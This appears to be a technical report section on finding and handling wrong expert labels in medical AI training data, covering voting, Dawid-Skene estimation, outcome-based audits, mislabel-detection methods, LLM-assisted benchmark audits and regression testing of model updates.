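Majority voting finds fewer errors than a single reader does when readers usually miss them. The first reviewers in Cecil and Freedman's study were a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers. Individually, they found only 21% of the errors in a reference set that medical experts later helped to build. If three such reviewers worked independently, a majority vote would find just 11%. Accepting an error flagged by any of the three would find 51%, but would also produce more false alarms.

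The same thing happened with atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in Fytas and colleagues' study. Counting it as present only when both radiologists reported it gave labels that agreed poorly with the senior radiologist's final decisions (kappa 0.21). Counting it when either radiologist reported it raised kappa to about 0.90. When the two disagreed, the senior radiologist evidently tended to side with the one who saw atelectasis.

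### Adjudication

In adjudication, the experts discuss a disagreement or a senior colleague decides. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020), three retina specialists each labelled 499 photographs of the back of the eye alone, and all three agreed on 329. They discussed the other 170 in writing, taking turns to review the image, explain their reasoning and change their label if they wished. A discussion ended when all three agreed or after 15 reviews.

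A developer learns more from adjudication than from a vote, because the written reasons can show that one specialist used a filter the others hadn't switched on, or confused two diseases. Adjudication is also expensive, and a large share of cases can need it. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of diagnostic reasoning, 182 of 211 cases did.

Adjudicators can be wrong as well. Those in Cecil and Freedman's study disagreed with one another on 19% of passages. They also read the earlier reviewers' comments before giving a final answer, and Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive but incorrect comment could sway them. The three retina specialists discussed only the images they disagreed on, so if they all made the same mistake on one of the other 329, it would have entered the reference standard.

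### Estimating each expert's errors

A majority vote treats a careful specialist and a careless one as equals. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate how often each expert errs even when nobody knows the true answers. The procedure alternates between two estimates:

1. Take the majority answer as a provisional truth for each case.
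2. Compare each expert's answers with the provisional truth to estimate her error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

In the notation of Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, $\pi_k$ is the share of cases whose true answer is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y}$ is the probability that expert $j$ answers $y$ when the truth is $k$. Step 3 then uses

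$$P(\text{truth}=k\mid \text{answers})\propto \pi_k\prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

Suppose 20% of X-rays show a nodule. Anna finds 95% of nodules and wrongly reports one on 2% of the X-rays without a nodule. Ben and Clara each find 60% of nodules and wrongly report one on 10% of the X-rays without a nodule. On one X-ray, Anna reports a nodule while Ben and Clara report none.

- **Nodule:** 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0304
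- **No nodule:** 0.80 × 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0130

The probability of a nodule is 0.0304/(0.0304 + 0.0130), or 70%, so Anna's reading outweighs the other two. It carries this much weight because she rarely raises false alarms. If she raised them as often as Ben and Clara do, the probability would be 32% and the majority's reading would prevail.

Walter and Irwig applied the same model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists had looked for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The table compares the error rates the model estimated with those obtained by treating the majority reading as correct.

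| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases missed, majority as truth | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Cases missed, model's estimate | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| False marks, majority as truth | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| False marks, model's estimate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Using the majority as the truth makes the radiologists look better than they are, because when two of them miss a case, the majority calls the man healthy and their misses count as correct. By the model's estimates, a man whom only radiologist 1 marked has a 27% chance of thickened pleura, compared with 6% for a man whom only radiologist 2 marked. A majority vote calls both men healthy, but a developer might want to send the first for another look.

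The estimates are imprecise despite the large number of X-rays, because so few men had the condition. The standard error of radiologist 1's miss rate is 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a few percent to over 40%.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the Dawid-Skene method on shop products labelled by simulated annotators. The method recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points when no annotators were deliberately unreliable, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed more than they over-reported, as the mammography consultants in Singapore did. *BayesPath* (2026) applies a variant of the method to an AI reader that labelled the same tissue slides repeatedly. The variant identified the reader's main confusions, such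 as mistaking heart tissue for other muscle, without any true labels.

The method needs at least three readers per case unless some of the error rates are already known. With two readers and a yes-or-no question, there are five unknowns and only three independent counts to estimate them from. A stored correction usually comes with only two readings, the model's and one expert's. Fytas and colleagues tried the method on pairs of radiologists, and for atelectasis its results agreed poorly with the senior radiologist's decisions (kappa 0.23).

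Pullin and colleagues also warn that the original procedure often estimates error rates of exactly zero. If an expert missed none of the few nodules she was shown, the formula would rule out a nodule whenever she answered "normal", whatever anyone else reported. Their software avoids this by starting from the mild assumption that experts are right about 60% of the time.

### Errors that experts share

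The Dawid-Skene method assumes that experts make errors independently of one another, given the true answer. Suppose 1,000 X-rays include 60 large nodules and 40 small ones. Ben and Clara trained together and mistake every small nodule for a vessel. Anna finds all 100 nodules, and nobody raises a false alarm.

| Anna | Ben | Clara | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | Nodule | Nodule | 60 |
| Nodule | Normal | Normal | 40 |
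| Normal | Normal | Normal | 900 |

The best explanation for these counts is that there are 60 nodules, Ben and Clara make no errors, and Anna raises a false alarm on 40 of the other 940 X-rays. If Ben and Clara missed nodules independently, each would sometimes find one that the other missed, which never happens here. The method therefore rates Anna, the only accurate reader, as the unreliable one. A developer who used its output to weight future corrections would give Anna's less influence.

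The disagreement would at least bring the 40 X-rays up for discussion. If Anna had trained with the other two, all three would call the small nodules normal, and kappa would be 1. Their answers would be the same if the 40 patients had only vessels, so nobody could distinguish the two situations using only the readers' answers.

Adding the AI model as another reader helps only if it learned from a different source. If it trained on labels from Ben and Clara, it will probably repeat their mistake and appear to confirm it.

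### Checking against what happened to the patient

Outside evidence can break such a tie, though each kind answers a different question.

| Evidence | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Whether a spot is cancer | Doctors take one only when they already suspect something |
| Follow-up scan | Whether a spot grows or disappears | It can take months or years |
| Laboratory test | Whether an infection or another measurable condition was present | The condition may have changed between the image and the test |
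| Later event, such as death | Whether a patient judged to be at high risk was | Treatment can prevent the event |

On the Bern records in the eleven-consultant study, the 11 models agreed with one another more about the patients who died (kappa 0.267) than about those who left alive (0.174), but they were also wrong more often about the patients who died. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that clinicians may agree more when predicting mortality. On average, the models correctly predicted 49% of the discharges and only 11% of the deaths, and the best of them predicted 354 of the 1,300 deaths. The higher kappa would have looked like a strength without the outcomes, because kappa measures only whether the models agree, not whether they are right.

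This exposes a flaw in the consultants' grades as training data, but the consultants never saw the Bern patients. Goh and colleagues' mammography study tested experts directly. Comparing its consultants with one another could have shown that some reported cancer more often than others, but showing that the group as a whole was biased towards reporting scans as normal required biopsies and follow-up.

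A developer can check stored corrections in the same way by linking each one to later results and counting errors separately by direction and type of finding. With only an overall error rate, the developer could miss, for example, that nearly all the wrong corrections were dismissals of small nodules. The outcome must also match the model's task, since many cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram weren't visible on it.

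### How outcomes can mislead

Walter and Irwig report that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test had no well-defined gold standard. Obtaining one is often too expensive, too risky for patients or unethical. Patient outcomes, where they exist, arrive late. If a developer retrains a model every month and follow-up takes two years, 24 versions of the model will have trained on a correction before anyone can check it against the patient's outcome.

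Successful treatment can make a correct grade of E look wrong, just as it can make a good alert look false. Some outcomes are also partly clinical decisions. Patients leave intensive care alive when a doctor decides they are well enough, so if doctors share a mistaken idea of who is stable, the discharge records will contain the same mistake.

Selective testing can make measured error rates too high or too low. Suppose radiologists dismiss a model's nodule flags in 1,000 patients and are wrong in 100 of them, an error rate of 10%. Over the next year, 30% of the patients with a missed nodule have a CT scan because of symptoms, and 5% of the others have one for unrelated reasons. The scans show a nodule in 30 patients and none in 45, so the error rate among scanned patients is 40%.

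A developer who looks only at the scanned patients will conclude that 40% of the dismissals were wrong, or only 3% if they assume that every unscanned patient was healthy. Scanning a random sample of the dismissed patients would give an unbiased estimate, but it would expose mostly healthy people to radiation. If the hospital knows how likely each kind of patient was to be scanned, the developer can instead give more weight to scanned patients from rarely scanned groups. In this example, each missed nodule found would count as 1/0.30 patients and each clear scan as 1/0.05, which recovers the original 100 patients with nodules and 900 without.

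### Hidden and repeated cases

A hospital can avoid the wait by mixing old cases with known outcomes into an expert's usual work. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest a similar screen using cases an expert panel has already solved, and they also suggest showing experts some cases twice. A biopsy or follow-up is a better source of answers for the mixed-in cases than a panel, which may share the expert's mistake.

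Showing an expert the same cases twice measures her inconsistency. If she makes random slips on a share $e$ of yes-or-no cases, her two answers will differ on $2e(1-e)$ of them, so a difference on 9.5% of repeated cases implies a slip rate of 5%. If she is wrong on 12% of the hidden cases with known answers, then beyond these slips she must be making a repeatable mistake on about 8% of cases. An expert who is consistently wrong gives matching answers on repeated cases, so the two kinds of case work best together.

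The number of hidden cases needed is larger than one might hope. Suppose a hospital considers an error rate of 5% acceptable and wants to detect a rate of 10%. It flags an expert who makes at least $c$ errors on $n$ cases, and chooses $c$ so that an expert with a 5% error rate has less than a 5% chance of being flagged. The chance of flagging an expert with error rate $p$ is

$$P(\text{flag})=\sum_{x=c}^{n}\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$$

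| Hidden cases | Errors needed for a flag | Chance of flagging a 5% error rate | Chance of flagging a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 4% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 55% |
| 150 | 13 | 4% | 75% |
| 200 | 16 | 4% | 86% |

So the hospital needs roughly 150 to 200 hidden cases per expert. A radiologist who gets one a day will need most of a working year to finish. Showing that one expert is better than another takes even more cases, because both error rates are uncertain. If the true rates are 5% and 10%, the hospital needs about 435 cases per expert for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

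A high error rate on one kind of case is much easier to find. If a radiologist dismisses half of all small nodules, 20 hidden small nodules are enough to detect the problem. Flagging anyone who makes four or more errors would catch her 99.9% of the time, and would wrongly flag someone with a 5% error rate less than 2% of the time. Looking for such errors is probably a better use of an audit than ranking experts, since Borgohain and Mariathas traced only a small share of the variance in HealthBench to individual physicians.

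An audit of corrections also has to show the expert a model's answer, because that is what she responds to in her daily work. Some of the hidden cases should come with a right answer, to measure how often she overrules it, and others with a wrong answer, to measure how often she accepts it. Each group needs enough cases to estimate its rate. The software must keep her answers to the hidden cases out of the patients' records.

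## Finding wrong labels already in the training data

A hospital that has stored corrections for years can't ask experts to recheck them all, so developers use software to find the labels most likely to be wrong. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes most of these methods as ways of giving each label a trust score, which should be higher for labels that are more likely to be true. The score usually comes from a model trained on the same labels. This works well for isolated mistakes but badly for mistakes the model has learned.

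### Predictions that contradict a label

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, compare each label with a prediction from a model that didn't train on that case. The developer splits the data into four parts, trains on three and predicts the fourth, and repeats this until every case has a held-out prediction. The method then has three steps:

1. For each label, average the probability that the model gives it over all the cases that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
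2. For each case, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, select the most probable. If there are none, leave the case out.
3. Flag the case if the selected label differs from the stored one.

Here is the method applied to six invented X-rays.

| X-ray | Stored label | Probability of "nodule" | Probability of "normal" | Selected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
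| A | nodule | 90% | 10% | nodule |
| B | nodule | 80% | 20% | nodule |
| C | nodule | 40% | 60% | none |
| D | normal | 5% | 95% | normal |
| E | normal | 15% | 85% | normal |
| F | normal | 85% | 15% | nodule |

The threshold for "nodule" is the average of 90%, 80% and 40%, which is 70%. The threshold for "normal" is the average of 95%, 85% and 15%, which is 65%. The method flags X-ray F because its 85% probability of a nodule exceeds 70%. It doesn't flag X-ray C, although "normal" is the more likely label there, because its 60% probability is below 65%. If a model is overconfident about one label, that label's threshold rises too, which prevents many false flags.

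A developer can use the same counts to estimate the experts' error rates. After the method scales the counts to include C, the set has an estimated four nodules, one of them labelled "normal", so the estimated miss rate is 25%. Six X-rays are far too few for a reliable estimate, but with thousands a developer could estimate the error rates needed to correct the model's probabilities.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning can find every wrong label under certain conditions. One condition is that the chance of an error depends only on the true label, so that experts miss large and small nodules equally often. The guarantee can therefore hold for experts who miss nodules more often than they raise false alarms, but not for an expert who misses only the small ones. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch, even on everyday photographs,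 between the errors that confident learning found and those that people recognised.

### How the loss changes during training

Networks tend to fit wrong labels late in training, so the loss on a wrongly labelled case often stays high for longer. The table shows the probability that a model might give to the stored label over five rounds of training.

| Stored label | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average loss |
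|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Wrong | 30% | 15% | 10% | 40% | 90% | 1.29 |

By the last round the losses are 0.03 and 0.11, so a developer who checked only that round might see nothing odd, but the average losses are much further apart.

Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, reviewed 60 medical papers published between 2016 and 2023. The most widely used signs of a wrong label were a high loss, or a similar measure of the prediction, and high model uncertainty. Both require a cut-off, which is hard to choose when nobody knows how many labels are wrong. George and colleagues describe one solution, which is to mislabel some cases on purpose and see what scores they get. The resulting cut-off is reliable only to the extent that the deliberate errors resemble the real ones.

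### Disagreement with similar cases

A network converts each image into a list of numbers before it produces an answer, and similar images get similar lists. A neighbour-based method finds, for example, the ten training images closest to an X-ray labelled "normal". If nine of them are labelled "nodule", it flags the X-ray.

Nguyen, Diakiw and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automated error detection in medical data using deep-learning and label-clustering*, group cases by the model's predictions instead. Their software finds one centre for each label, then measures the distance $a$ from a case to the centre for its own label and the distance $b$ to the centre for the other label. The score is $a-b$, averaged over several models, so a case with a high score is closer to cases with the other label. If the "normal" centre is at a nodule probability of 10% and the "nodule" centre is at 90%,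 an X-ray labelled "normal" with a probability of 80% scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

The researchers reported an accuracy of up to 85% in finding deliberately reversed labels. They tested the software on 2,660 smartphone motion records of people sitting or standing, not on diagnoses, and about 750 of the records had reversed labels. The software flagged the same number of records, the 28.2% with the highest scores, and 84.9% of the flags were right. It found about 640 of the errors, missed about 110 and wrongly flagged about 110 correct labels. A hospital wouldn't know how many labels were wrong, so it wouldn't know how many records to flag. Sitting and standing were also unusually easy to tell apart, since models trained on the original labels were over 99% accurate.

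The results on real patient records are less convincing. The model used laboratory tests, age and sex to predict whether a patient received inpatient or outpatient care. The software removed 1,323 of 4,412 records as errors, and accuracy on the cleaned validation data rose from 78.0% to 98.6%. On 400 records that the software hadn't cleaned, accuracy was about the same whether or not the training data had been cleaned.

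Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to errors in the 400 test records. But removing every patient whose label is hard for the model to predict would also raise accuracy on the patients who remain, even if all the labels were right. Two patients with similar blood tests can receive different care for reasons that the tests don't show. A flag may therefore mean only that the available data don't explain the label.

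### Reviewing cases on a fixed budget

Active label cleaning ranks cases so that experts review the most useful ones first. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, score a case with a single stored label $\tilde y$ as

$$\Phi(x)=-\ln p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)-H(p_\theta)$$

The first term is the loss on the stored label. The second, $H(p_\theta)=-\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when the model is undecided. The entropy is subtracted to move ambiguous cases down the list, because they can need several opinions before a majority forms.

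Suppose two X-rays are labeled "normal". If the model gives the first a 98% probability of showing a nodule, its score is 3.91 − 0.10 = 3.81. If the model gives the second a 60% probability, its score is 0.92 − 0.67 = 0.25. Experts relabel the first X-ray until one answer has a majority, then move down the list until the budget runs out. The developer can retrain the model on the new labels along the way.

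The researchers simulated this on 26,684 chest X-rays labelled for signs of pneumonia, with 12.6% of the labels wrong. Ranking the X-rays with an ordinary network required a third as many new labels to reach 90% correct as choosing them at random. But reaching 90% removes only about a fifth of the errors. The researchers left the entropy term out of this simulation because it made less difference on X-rays than on photographs.

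The ranking also flags some correct labels. In one case, this happened because the model confused lung nodules with signs of pneumonia. An expert who reviews such a case can confirm the label, so a false flag does less harm than it would if software changed labels automatically.

Software had extracted the original labels in this test from radiology reports, and Bernhardt and colleagues added errors by randomly reversing a tenth of the labels in one large category, so none of the wrong labels came from an expert's reading. By the published counts, the reversals make up about 1,250 of the 3,352 errors, or 37%.

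### Why tests on random errors look too good

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 X-rays, of which 1,000 show a nodule, and experts have labelled 60 of those 1,000 "normal". Assume that the model's held-out predictions match the experts' labelling rate for each kind of case, and that it recognises every X-ray without a nodule. The table shows what confident learning would find.

| Where the 60 errors are | Model's nodule probability for the mislabelled cases | Threshold for "nodule" | Errors flagged |
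|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all 1,000 nodules | 94% | 94% | 60 |
| All among 100 small nodules | 40% | 97% | 0 |

The number of errors is the same, but in the second row the model has learned that a small nodule usually gets the label "normal". Loss-based methods do even worse. The loss is 0.51 on a small nodule wrongly labelled "normal" and 0.92 on one correctly labelled "nodule", so the correct labels look more suspicious. Neighbour-based methods have the same problem, because most of the similar X-rays carry the same wrong label.

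Real errors seem to be easier for models to learn than artificial ones. In *AlleNoise* (2024), a collection of text-classification examples with real labelling errors, a model reproduced up to 70% of the wrong labels during training, compared with 2–8% for the two more elaborate kinds of artificial error. A method that looks for labels the model contradicts can't flag a wrong label that the model reproduces. Similarly, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) reports that Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for training on wrong labels, failed in ways that didn't appear with another kind of artificial error at comparable rates.

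Bernhardt and colleagues found a smaller difference on photographs. With 40% of the labels wrong, they relabelled the most suspicious tenth of the images. Of those images, 97.5% had wrong labels when the errors were random, and 86.8% did when the errors depended on the image. But on average, the right label was the most common one in each category, unlike in the small-nodule example. The researchers acknowledge that consistent errors may stay hidden.

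Few medical studies test for this. Wei and colleagues consider case-dependent errors the most compelling kind to simulate, but found that researchers rarely simulate them. A developer could have experts review a random sample of unflagged labels, but that is inefficient when errors are rare. In the example, 300 randomly chosen "normal" X-rays would contain about two of the 60 missed nodules.

### Tracing a wrong prediction to its causes

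A confirmed wrong prediction gives the developer a better place to start. Suppose a CT scan shows that the model has missed a nodule. The developer can then ask which training cases caused the mistake, by estimating each one's influence:

$$I_k=\mathcal L(x^*;\theta)-\mathcal L(x^*;\theta^{-k})$$

Here $\mathcal L(x^*;\theta)$ is the model's loss on the new patient's confirmed diagnosis. As in CINCER, $\theta^{-k}$ are the parameters after training without case $k$, and the software estimates the effect of removing the case instead of retraining. If $I_k$ is positive, removing the case would improve the prediction.

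Suppose the training set has five X-rays like the new one, all showing nodules, but three are labeled "normal". The model gives the new patient a 40% probability of a nodule, for a loss of 0.92. Removing one "normal" label would raise the probability to 50% and reduce the loss to 0.69, so its influence is +0.22. Removing one "nodule" label would lower the probability to 25% and increase the loss to 1.39, so its influence is −0.47. The three wrong labels can be identified by their positive influence even though they are the majority, because the CT scan supplied evidence that the training labels didn't contain.

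Removing one wrong label has much less effect in a large group of similar cases. If 60 of 100 similar nodules have the wrong label, removing one of the 60 raises the probability of the correct label only from 40% to 40.4%, so the developer has to examine the most influential cases together. Some of these cases may be labeled correctly, because X-rays of real vessels that resemble the nodule would also have a positive influence.

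Wei and colleagues describe an influence-based study that used MRI scans to detect narrowing of the spinal canal. The study measured self-influence, the effect of a training case on the model's loss for that case. A wrongly labelled case tends to reduce its own loss without helping the model on other patients. Self-influence needs no confirmed outcome, so it is less suited to finding errors that many cases share.

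### Audits by language models

Language models can check a label by looking up the rule behind it and working through the patient's record. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, a collection of questions that ask for a medical score, such as a patient's risk of stroke. GPT-4 had extracted the facts from patient notes and scripts had calculated the scores, so the original errors weren't clinicians' mistakes.

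The audit of the 1,047 test questions had three stages:

1. **Checking.** Gemini 2.5 Pro examined each label and its derivation five times. At least four of the five runs found a problem with 279 labels (26.6%).
2. **Recalculating.** The same model calculated each score from the note without seeing the old label, and could answer that the note lacked the necessary information. Its five runs agreed well enough to give a new answer to 887 questions, and 286 of those answers contradicted the old label.
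3. **Physician review.** Three physicians recalculated 50 of the most disputed scores, with one physician per case. In most cases they saw neither label.

The physicians agreed with the new label in 37 of the 50 cases and with the old one in 10, so the old labels were usually wrong, but so were 13 of the new ones. The physicians reviewed only the largest disagreements, so these figures don't give the error rate for the whole benchmark. Five copies of one model can also agree on a wrong label because they all misread a rule in the same way.

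After the first stage, a physician had also checked seven flags and agreed with all of them. That is weaker evidence, because he had read the model's criticism first and it could have influenced his judgment.

Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. Gemini had produced the new training labels, and physicians hadn't checked them.

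| Test | Before training | Trained on old labels | Trained on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions with physicians' answers | 28% | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 questions with the new labels | not given | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The advantage on the physicians' questions was 13.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 16.6), but the interval is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty from testing on only 50 questions. In the larger test, a model that learned a mistake from Gemini's training labels would be marked correct if Gemini had made the same mistake in the test labels. On related medical tests, the advantage was only about one point. Training on the old labels also improved the model, probably because most of them were right.

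Grading leading language models against the old labels also understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 points. According to *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), the benchmark now has a maintained successor with corrected labels.

Correcting training labels doesn't always matter this much. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* compared recorded diagnoses of gestational diabetes, diabetes that begins in pregnancy, with validated ones. The records missed 564 of 3,952 cases, and 771 of the 4,159 recorded diagnoses were not confirmed. Correcting the training labels had a negligible effect on a logistic regression model, but correcting the test labels raised its measured performance.

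The type of error may explain the difference. If missed and false diagnoses are spread evenly over patients, they barely change how a simple model ranks those patients. But a faulty script in MedCalc-Bench could repeat the same error for every patient whose score it calculated.

### Rare cases that look like errors

Suppose 1,000 correctly labelled X-rays look alike to a model, and 990 show a common disease while 10 show a rare one. The model gives the rare disease a probability of about 1% for each X-ray. The loss is then 4.6 on the rare cases and 0.01 on the common ones, so the ten rare cases look the most likely to be mislabelled. Comparing their labels with those of similar X-rays would also make them look wrong, because nearly all of their neighbours are labelled with the common disease.

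Confident learning's thresholds don't help here. If these are the only cases of the rare disease, its threshold falls to 1%, which all ten cases reach. If the threshold for the common disease is 95%, for example, they reach that too. The method then selects the more probable label, the common disease, and so flags all ten cases.

George and colleagues warn that most detection methods tend to flag uncommon labels, which are often the most useful ones. One remedy is to rank the cases separately for each label. If the developer then acts only on the most suspicious tenth of each group, one of the ten rare cases is at risk instead of all of them. Training on altered copies of the images, such as rotated ones, can also help the model recognise a rare but distinctive disease, so that its labels look less suspicious. This helps little if the two diseases look alike in the images.

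### What to do with a flagged label

The developer can send a flagged case to an expert, give it less weight in training, replace its label with probabilities, or delete it. Suppose a training set has 20 similar X-rays, ten labelled with a common disease and ten with a rare one, and the software flags all ten rare labels. The table shows the probability the model would then assign to the rare disease for the next similar patient.

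| Remedy | If two flags are right | If eight flags are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Expert review, without mistakes | 40% | 10% |
| Weight reduced to a fifth | 17% | 17% |
| Label changed to 30% rare, 70% common | 15% | 15% |
| Deletion | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the expert's figures are correct. All three automatic remedies are worse than leaving the labels alone if only two flags are right, and better if eight are. The developer can find out which situation applies by having experts review a sample of the flags for each disease.

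Deletion is the riskiest choice for a rare disease because it can leave the model with no examples. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* that rare diseases already have so few examples that models perform much worse on them. Northcutt and colleagues delete flagged cases but give the remaining ones more weight to compensate. In the table of six X-rays, each remaining nodule would count as 4/3 of a case. This restores the number of nodules but not their variety. If the deleted cases were all small nodules, the large ones would count for more.

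Because detection is uncertain, Wei and colleagues recommend reducing a suspect label's weight or revising it rather than deleting it. Both methods keep some information about a rare disease, but reducing the weight also weakens correct labels, and a probabilistic label taken from the model can repeat the model's mistake. Expert review avoids these problems if the expert is right, and adjudication can settle cases where experts disagree. Expert review takes the most time per case, but a rare disease has few cases to review. For a common disease with thousands of similar examples, deleting ten correct labels would barely change the model, so a developer can reserve expert review for rare diseases.

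## Testing, releasing and reversing a corrected model

To measure the harm from a batch of corrections, a developer can train one model with the batch and another without it, then compare their answers on a trusted test set. The developer does not need to know which corrections are wrong.

### Training with and without the corrections

The two models should differ only in whether they were trained on the batch. If the developer compares the new model with the one already in the hospital, and has also added a year of new data, either the batch or the new data could have caused any harm. To test a constraint, the developer trains the comparison model with the constraint's weight $\lambda$ set to zero.

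Training involves chance, so even two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Suppose two models trained without the batch disagree on 20 of 1,000 test cases. If one model trained with the batch gets a dozen cases wrong that the other two get right, chance could easily explain the errors. But if five models trained with the batch all get the same dozen cases wrong, and five trained without it all get them right, the batch is almost certainly the cause.

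Leaving a single correction out of training rarely has a measurable effect. It is more useful to leave out one group at a time, such as all dismissals of small nodules or all corrections that cite a particular guideline. If the model finds more small nodules when trained without the dismissals, an expert should review those dismissals.

### Why the correcting experts shouldn't label the test set

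Suppose 30 of the 1,000 X-rays in a test set each show one small nodule. The old model finds 24 of the nodules. The radiologists who correct it mistake all 30 for vessels, and after training on their corrections the new model finds none. The two models agree on everything else. Accuracy measured against CT scans falls by 2.4 percentage points. If the same radiologists label the test set, accuracy appears to rise by 2.4 points, because each of the 24 nodules the new model no longer finds counts as a false alarm removed.

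The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, raises this problem in its December 2024 guidance on planned updates to AI devices. It asks manufacturers whether errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them. Training the device on the labellers' corrections is a direct way to make the two sets of errors correlated.

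Even a good test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries 20 useless updates on the same cases, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. The FDA therefore asks how a manufacturer will prevent bias when reusing test data.

The set must include enough of the patients whom a wrong correction could harm. A random sample of 1,000 patients will include only about ten with a condition that affects 1% of patients. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), a paper on updating language software, suggests that developers can collect critical cases for comparing versions. For a chest X-ray model, these could include confirmed nodules behind the heart. If the correction is a constraint, the cases should include some where the constraint changes the model's answer, because the wrong sign constraint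 in the robot experiment passed an ordinary accuracy check.

### An update that fixes 30 cases and breaks 12

Suppose an update corrects the model's answers on 30 of 1,000 test cases but introduces errors on 12 that it previously got right. The net gain is 18 cases, so accuracy rises by 1.8 percentage points. The table shows the effect if all 12 new errors and none of the corrections are in a subgroup of 60 patients, such as those with scarred lungs.

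| Patients | Number | Right before | Fixed | Broken | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With scarred lungs | 60 | 54 (90%) | 0 | 12 | 42 (70%) |
| All others | 940 | 846 (90%) | 30 | 0 | 876 (93.2%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 30 | 12 | 918 (91.8%) |

Accuracy in the subgroup falls by 20 points if none of the 30 fixes are there, and by 15 points if three are.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the broken cases negative flips and measures their share of all cases:

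$$\text{NFR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big(\hat y_i^{\text{new}}\neq y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\text{old}}=y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true answer for case $i$, and $\hat y_i^{\text{old}}$ and $\hat y_i^{\text{new}}$ are the two models' answers. The negative flip rate is 1.2% overall and 20% in the subgroup. *MUSCLE* (2024) describes a related measure, the share of the old model's right answers that the new one keeps, which is 98.7% overall and 78% in the subgroup.

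To check whether the overall gain could be luck, the developer can use a paired test called McNemar's test. The 958 cases on which neither model gained or lost play no part in it. If the update made no real difference to accuracy, each of the other 42 would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would then be

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{42}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{42}\approx0.008$$

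So the improvement and the harm are probably both real. In the subgroup, the correction caused 12 breaks and no fixes, and a split that uneven would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.0005. A developer who tested 20 subgroups would need a stricter cut-off than the usual 0.05, because at that level one false alarm would be likely. Dividing 0.05 by 20 gives a cut-off of 0.0025, and this result is still below it.

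The test can miss harm in small groups. Even with no fixes, it takes at least six breaks to bring $p$ below 0.05, which is a 10-point fall among 60 patients and a 60-point fall among ten. A non-significant result in a small subgroup is therefore poor evidence of safety, and an expert should look at the broken cases one by one. An expert can review twelve images quickly and will easily notice if they all show small nodules.

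The test also gives every flip the same weight, even if the 30 fixes are false alarms removed and the 12 breaks are missed cancers. It ignores changes that don't cross the model's threshold. If the average probability for small nodules falls from 90% to 60%, the model's answers might all stay the same at a 50% threshold, but the next batch of similar corrections could push many of these nodules below the threshold.

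Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a gradual decline. Suppose a developer accepts any update that lowers sensitivity, the share of true cases the model finds, by less than 2 percentage points. Five updates that each lower it by 1.5 points would all pass, even though they lower it by 7.5 points in total. The FDA guidance recommends comparing a modified device with both the original version and the last modified one.

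Developers can also train a model to make fewer negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) aims to minimize them without losing performance. *FlipGuard* (2024) describes another method, focal distillation, which gives some cases more weight during training, typically those the old model got right. But the training labels determine which old answers count as right. If a radiologist has wrongly overruled a correct answer, the label marks that answer as a mistake, so the method won't protect it.

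### What to record

When a CT scan shows that a correction was wrong, the developer needs to find the models trained on it and look for other corrections that are wrong for the same reason.

| Record | Use after an error comes to light |
|---|---|
| Who made the correction | Find that person's other corrections on similar cases |
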